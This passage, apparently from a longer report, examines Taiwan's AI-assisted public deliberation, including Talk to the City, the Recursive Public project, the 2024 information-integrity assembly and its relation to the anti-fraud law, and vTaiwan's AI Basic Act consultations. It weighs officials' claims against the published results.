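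Hou also planned to test Talk to the City against a report written by people. The facilitators would group the opinions and write one report, while the tool produced another from the same discussions. The academy would publish both and invite participants back to comment. They could point out omissions or misinterpretations in either report that the developers' own accuracy checks were less likely to reveal. Hou and the facilitators had decided against a survey before the workshop because it would be out of context and might disturb how participants interacted.

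Hou said most engineers in the wider g0v community had not yet heard of the tool, so she arranged to register Turan for a short talk at g0v's hackathon on 9 December. A volunteer planned to try it on old debates from Join, the government's participation platform, including those on same-sex marriage. Cui wanted vTaiwan to use it to discuss the government's AI basic law once a draft was out.

### Recursive Public

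*Recursive Public* was one of ten projects that OpenAI funded to explore democratic input into AI. The team from Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute recruited 528 people for an international group, 327 for an international youth group and 212 for a Taiwanese one. About half of the international group lived in the United Kingdom, about half worked in or around AI, and roughly 65% were men.

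The team used Talk to the City to analyze the priorities that the international group had set. Participants had voted in Polis on 389 statements about what AI governance should deal with. The team kept the 250 statements that had more than five votes and on which over 75% of voters gave the same answer, and the program sorted these into nine clusters. An analyst then wrote the cluster descriptions by hand. The team also replaced two of the program's proposed labels. The cluster on AI's own use of energy and materials changed from "AI and Environmental Sustainability" to "Conservationism", and the one on using AI to protect nature changed from "AI in Environmental Sustainability and Conservation" to "Techno-environmentalism".

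The team found more agreement on digital rights, for example, than on geopolitics or international governance. But it had removed the most disputed statements before making the map, so even the subjects with less agreement showed strong agreement. Removing those statements was a sensible way to look for shared priorities, though it left out many of the statements where a reader might look for a crux.

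The Taiwanese group discussed a narrower question, whether AI should change its answers on human rights to suit local culture or law. It voted on 75 statements in Polis, and about 40 people then met in person. They mostly agreed that AI companies should not decide what counts as biased, but argued over who should have the final say. Most also wanted users to be able to switch between kinds of answers, but they still disagreed strongly about whether models should adapt to local culture at all.

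People, not Talk to the City, summarized that meeting. The project's report therefore supports Cui's statement that the map came from the international track. But Hou had found a version in Traditional Chinese online, and Cui could not say where it came from. A student who was preparing the Taiwanese results for the tool may have made it. "There is currently too much version of that," Cui said.

The team gave its findings to OpenAI. The team acknowledged that the pilot, unlike vTaiwan's usual consultations, did not end with a robust decision-making process, and recommended that future ones contribute to specific decisions, regulation or legislation.

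## The 2024 assembly on information integrity and later consultations, to 2026

The ministry's second alignment assembly was much more closely connected to legislation than its first. On 23 March 2024, 447 people spent an afternoon discussing by online video how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity". Less than two months later, Taiwan's cabinet approved an anti-fraud bill, and Tang has since said that the participants' ideas became law.

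Tang gave several reasons for the topic. In a talk transcribed on archive.tw, which publishes Tang's meetings and speeches, Tang said the latest AI could convincingly imitate people in text, images, sound and video. Deepfake fraud had also been one of the main harms people raised in 2023. Delegates around the Summit for Democracy had largely agreed to start with information integrity, because a society that can't coordinate can't deal with AI's other risks either.

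### Recruitment by text message

The assembly was a deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they discuss an issue in small groups. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University ran it for the ministry with Stanford University. According to the ministry's official report, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the organizers sent 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers, using 111, the short number that Taiwan reserves for government messages. They received 1,760 valid responses and chose participants by gender, age and place of residence. The 447 who attended sat in 44 groups, 12 of them for people who work in the digital sector. Liu (2024) notes in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* that 436 people stayed throughout and completed both surveys.

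The 2024 group was much broader than the mostly young contest entrants and experts of 2023, with 29% aged 60 or older. Tang overstated the rigor of the new sampling in calling it as rigorous as "the most rigorous of polls". About 170,000 of the messages arrived, by Tang's count, so only around one in a hundred led to a valid response. Some 88% of participants had a college education or more. The organizers had wanted about 54% to need a computer or the internet at work, to match the workforce, but 93% did. They weighted the results by gender, age and region, which doesn't correct for either problem.

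Tang responded to worries about digital exclusion by saying that the relevant public for this topic is already online. That is partly reasonable, but people with little education or little confidence online may encounter scams differently, and the assembly heard from few of them.

### Four questions and an automated chair

The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists the four questions:

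1. Should large platforms regulate themselves more strictly, or should the government supervise them more closely?
2. How can platforms use AI to analyze new threats to information integrity?
3. How can AI help their users to maintain it?
4. How can AI help platforms to raise its standards?

The organizers wrote policy proposals under each question and prepared a booklet with arguments for and against them. Seven experts had advised on the material in February. Participants watched two short videos and then talked in groups of about ten on Stanford's online platform, without a human facilitator. The software timed the speakers, set their order, prompted quiet people to talk and displayed a live transcript. Each group then picked two questions for a panel of experts. The questions included how Taiwan could enforce fines against foreign companies, and how a government could judge whether content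 was true without suppressing free speech.

Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the discussions. The ministry counted 6 or more as support.

| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| The government should bear primary responsibility | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| The government should heavily fine platforms that harm information integrity through AI | 85.5% | −4.4 |
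| AI systems that break the standards should be suspended until corrected | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-generated content | 89% | +2.6 |
| Platforms should make users label or watermark AI-generated content | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| Platforms should tell users who have seen misinformation and correct it | 82.1% | −6.7 |
| Platforms' generative AI should draw on diverse sources | 90.1% | −2.7 |
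| Platforms should make it easy to report content and to appeal | 81.9% | −8.4 |
| An independent citizens' group should oversee fact-checking | 79.4% | −4.3 |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyze content and data | 55.6% | −27.5 |

The ministry correctly reported in its summary that 85% of citizens wanted platforms to regulate themselves more and take primary responsibility, but about as many thought the government should have primary responsibility. Most people supported both, although the first question asked them to choose between the two.

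Support for most proposals fell, though usually from a very high starting point. The organizers concluded that people had become more cautious after learning how complicated the subject was. Changes of two or three points may mean little, and the published results do not show which were statistically significant. The drop in support for disclosing algorithms, from 83% to 56%, is too large to dismiss, but the report does not explain it.

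Opinions of AI itself became stronger in both directions. The share who saw a positive effect on daily life rose by 9 points to 76.5%, and the share who saw a negative effect rose by 19 points to 34.9%. Participants' scores on the knowledge test rose by about half a question. Trust in the ministry rose from 59% to 68%. This was useful to Tang because legislators had been asking whether the public would accept a ministry with more power over platforms.

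Unlike in 2023, the organizers published participants' ratings of the event. Participants gave it 8.00 out of 10 overall. The platform scored 8.47 for giving everyone a chance to join in and 8.12 for fairly equal participation. Scores were lower for the group discussions (7.01) and for their coverage of the important aspects of a topic (7.04). Software that shares out speaking time well but doesn't prompt people to develop a point might produce this pattern.

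### Where Talk to the City came in

The discussions did not run on Talk to the City, and the ministry did not use it to turn them into policy. Tang said so on 9 May 2024 to a British team studying Taiwan's methods. According to the transcript on archive.tw, when a visitor asked whether people were sceptical of AI analysis, Tang replied that the tool "remains experimental" and that the ministry had not used it when drafting the anti-fraud bill. Staff had instead read the material from Stanford's platform in the "old-fashioned" way.

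The ministry planned to use Talk to the City afterwards so that people could return to the discussion and share it with their communities. Tang considered sharing the discussion the hardest part of any small assembly, because participants reach an agreement and then go home to people who weren't there.

Earlier in the same meeting, however, Tang had called Stanford's tool the "during part" and Talk to the City the "after part", which could take the whole transcript and automatically find clusters, divisions and possible bridging statements. Read alone, this description gives the impression that the ministry had already used Talk to the City this way. Tang also compared the voting on Stanford's platform to "a real-time POLIS", though Polis was not part of the assembly either.

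The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *數位發展部業務概況報告* (2024) says that in December 2023 the ministry subsidized the Taiwan AI Academy's foundation and an overseas organization called "AOI" (presumably the AI Objectives Institute) to develop AI deliberation tools suited to Taiwan. The report, which the ministry sent to the legislature in March, says the work was to continue in 2024 but does not name Talk to the City or any finished product.

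### The meeting with the companies

On 17 April, the ministry put the participants' concerns to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It asked how they would identify AI-generated content and whether they would submit their language models to its AI evaluation center, which had opened in December 2023. In the assembly, 87.9% had supported adding information integrity to the center's tests.

The companies mostly described measures that they had already introduced or were about to. Google was labelling AI-generated videos on YouTube, Meta planned to add labels, and OpenAI was adopting C2PA, a standard for recording where a file comes from. All three responded positively to the idea of testing, and a ministry official, Timmy Lin, told the British visitors that Meta and OpenAI had tentatively agreed to it. The companies responded quickly, but this is weak evidence of the assembly's influence, since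 they operate worldwide and had their own reasons to label AI content.

Tang also wanted the public to help define the center's standards at least twice a year, because researchers and other people may mean different things by "accurate."

### Did the assembly change the anti-fraud law?

Taiwan had been tightening its fraud laws for some time. New telecom and online fraud cases rose every year from 2019 to 2023, according to *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討*, a report by the Control Yuan, the government's oversight body. In 2023 the legislature amended five laws. According to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *黃仁勳教你存股*, these already required platforms to use real names for online investment advertisements. Shan's *Legislature passes stiffer jail, fine for deepfake fraud* reports that the maximum sentence for fraud with computer-generated images or voices became seven years.

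Legislators also thought that the digital ministry was doing too little. They had complained that the government's anti-fraud plan mentioned the ministry only ten times, against 127 for the interior ministry, and they had required it to report on its efforts every quarter. Its report for the first quarter of 2024, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *針對堵詐、阻詐成效（第一季）書面報告* (2024), covers online shops, payment firms and game credits, but mentions neither the assembly nor a new bill.

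The cabinet approved the bill on 9 May, the same day Tang met the British team and 47 days after the assembly. Chin reported in *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams* that it required large foreign platforms to appoint a legal representative in Taiwan and remove scam advertisements. The legislature passed the bill on 12 July (Chung 2024, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*), and the act is dated 31 July (李 2025, *解析打詐專法*).

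Tang told the visitors in May that the assembly's "three major suggestions" were in the draft. Lin's slides that day listed the three points of consensus as regulating AI's harms, improving platforms' ability to analyze and identify content, and setting standards for evaluating platforms. Two years later, in an Oxford talk, Tang again spoke of three ideas that became law, but they were much more specific and came from individual tables. The table below compares them with the bill and with the assembly's published results. The bill's details come from Chin, Euroview's *Cabinet proposes stricter anti-fraud measures* (2024) and Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024).

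| Idea in Tang's 2026 account | Cabinet's bill | Published assembly results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a warning on every online advertisement until someone signs for it digitally | Platforms must verify and disclose who is advertising | Support for labels on AI content, but nothing about signing advertisements |
| Make a platform repay what a user loses to an unsigned, unsolicited advertisement | Platforms are liable for fraudulent content and face fines of NT$2.5 million to NT$25 million | Support for heavy fines, but nothing about repaying victims |
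| Slow a foreign platform's video by 1% for each day it ignores the rules | Bandwidth limits or blocking for severe breaches | Support for suspending AI systems and users, but nothing about bandwidth |

The ideas resemble the bill. Participants may well have suggested them, since the 44 groups said far more than a survey could record and staff read the discussions. But Tang's account of how the assembly adopted them doesn't match the official report. Tang said that all three passed a final vote, with more than 85% of participants happy with the package and the rest able to live with it. The published survey contains no such package. Its figures of around 85% are for separate proposals that the organizers had written, and the remaining participants gave those proposals scores from 0 (outright opposition) to 5 (neutral).

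Tang also misstated the timing, saying that the advertisements were "regulated by law only two months after" the assembly. The cabinet approved the bill about two months after the assembly, but the legislature did not pass it until July.

In a June 2026 podcast, transcribed on archive.tw, Tang recalled promising as minister that whatever everyone agreed on would go into the draft. The ministry's report is more modest, saying that the opinions can serve as references for the authorities and that they "correspond to" the cabinet's draft, including its rule that advertisements must disclose deepfaked or AI-generated images of people. It also lists advocating for legislation based on public feedback among the event's achievements.

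The assembly probably supported the law more than it caused it. The government was already moving towards real-name advertising and tougher treatment of deepfakes, and the survey gave the ministry evidence that people wanted platforms held responsible. Tang's remarks in May 2024 partly support this reading. Tang said that legislators already knew about deepfake fraud, because scammers were impersonating them, and that they were pleased to see the level of public support. The assembly may also have shaped some details of the law, such as the bandwidth limits. Checking this would take a draft of the bill from before 23 March and the transcripts of the tables that Tang described.

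Tang also said in the podcast that advertisements for impersonation and investment scams fell by more than 94% between January and December 2025, citing ministry data given to Reuters. In the Oxford talk, Tang applied the same figure to deepfake investment scams themselves and called the problem "all but solved". Victims' losses could fall by much less than the advertisements if scammers move to private messages. Even complete success would be evidence that the law and its enforcement worked, regardless of who first thought of the rules.

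### The ministry after Tang

Tang left office on 20 May 2024, before the bill passed, so the ministry had to enforce it under a new minister, Huang Yen-nun. He soon promised a website where people could report suspected scams for AI to analyze (Shan, *Ministry to build fraud-reporting system*). Under the enforcement rules, large platforms could be fined up to NT$25 million for leaving a fraudulent advertisement up more than 24 hours after the government reported it (Shan, 2024, *Ministry unveils online fraud enforcement rules*).

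Some of the companies' measures predated the assembly. Google had begun verifying advertisers worldwide in 2020 and added checks on financial advertisements in Taiwan in 2022, according to the reporter 劉, who covered a ministry event with Google, LINE and Meta in August 2024. Enforcement was more difficult on Facebook. Digital Watch's *Taiwan targets Facebook scam ads with new penalties* reports that Huang planned to penalize Meta for failing to enforce real-name verification. It cites a CommonWealth Magazine estimate that scams cost Taiwanese victims NT$400 million a day, with 70% of losses tied to Facebook.

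Tang believed in 2026 that civic infrastructure has to survive a change of government, and that Taiwan's had. Tang said at Oxford that the Join platform was attracting more people than before. Tang also said that the ministry had held an assembly on AI in the public sector and now held one "for every category of AI risk", but gave no dates, participant numbers or results for any of them. The public-sector assembly may have been the 2023 workshops, where the government's own use of AI was one of the six themes.

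### vTaiwan and the AI Basic Act

vTaiwan did lose its government support. By 2025 it was a group of five to seven active volunteers whose events drew about 50 people, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*. It was this group that took up the government's planned basic law on AI, as Jia-Wei Cui had hoped in 2023. It worked with the Taiwan Network Information Center, which manages the country's internet names and addresses.

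Yang and Bachmann (2025) describe the process, which they helped to design, in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*. By 17 December 2024, 104 people had voted in Polis on what Taiwan should consider when regulating AI, and Polis had divided them into five opinion groups. The organizers used ChatGPT to summarize how the groups differed and drew the result as a tree of disagreements.

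Three days later, 44 people who had signed up met in Taipei to discuss the five most divisive statements. They rated each one from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) using Mentimeter, a live polling tool. People from different sides then explained their reasons, and everyone rated the statements again.

The largest reported shift was on whether governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes, where the average rose from −0.17 to 0.69. Fifty-three percent of participants changed their vote on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, and the average fell from −0.03 to −0.34. Only 30% changed their vote on leaving AI's effects on industry to the market, and opinion stayed almost as divided as before.

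Support for a similar disclosure proposal had already collapsed in the March assembly. Both groups, one recruited at random and the other made up of volunteers, became less keen on disclosure after discussing it. Neither report gives the participants' reasons, but perhaps people first think of disclosure as simple honesty and then hear about trade secrets, or about scammers studying the rules.

Yang and Bachmann conclude that deliberation reduced polarization and built consensus, but their data support this only weakly. Their consensus index rose from 0.41 to 0.43 on stereotypes and from 0.44 to 0.47 on holding developers accountable for harm. They also note that participants could see the results live, which may have drawn some towards the majority. Participants liked the event and gave an average of 1.60 out of 2 to the statement that it had helped them learn new perspectives.

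vTaiwan presented its method and findings to the National Human Rights Commission in March 2025. Cui told People Powered that some of the feedback had found its way into the commission's recommendations on the draft AI Basic Act, which the legislature was still reviewing at the time. He did not say which points. The influence was therefore indirect, through an advisory body and a bill that legislators could still change.

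In December 2024 vTaiwan also held an event on the new anti-fraud law. Cui thought that human rights were neglected in the rush to prevent crime while the law was being made. This criticism is a useful addition to the March assembly, whose four questions were about platforms and AI even though the cabinet's package also gave the police new surveillance powers.

The volunteers used ChatGPT and Claude to summarize opinions, and asked participants to vote on whether the summaries were accurate. Tang had suggested a similar check for Talk to the City's chatbots in 2023. The volunteers also tried using AI to remove offensive or emotional wording from comments, but this worked less well. The Mandarin word 車手 can mean an ordinary driver or someone who withdraws cash for a fraud gang, and the AI replaced it with "Basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused the other participants.

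Members of the governing party took an interest in the discussion of the fraud law, and vTaiwan's proposal on Join gathered enough support to require a follow-up meeting, due in October 2025. Cui said the group had no figures for how many policies it had directly shaped, so it watched for signs like these.
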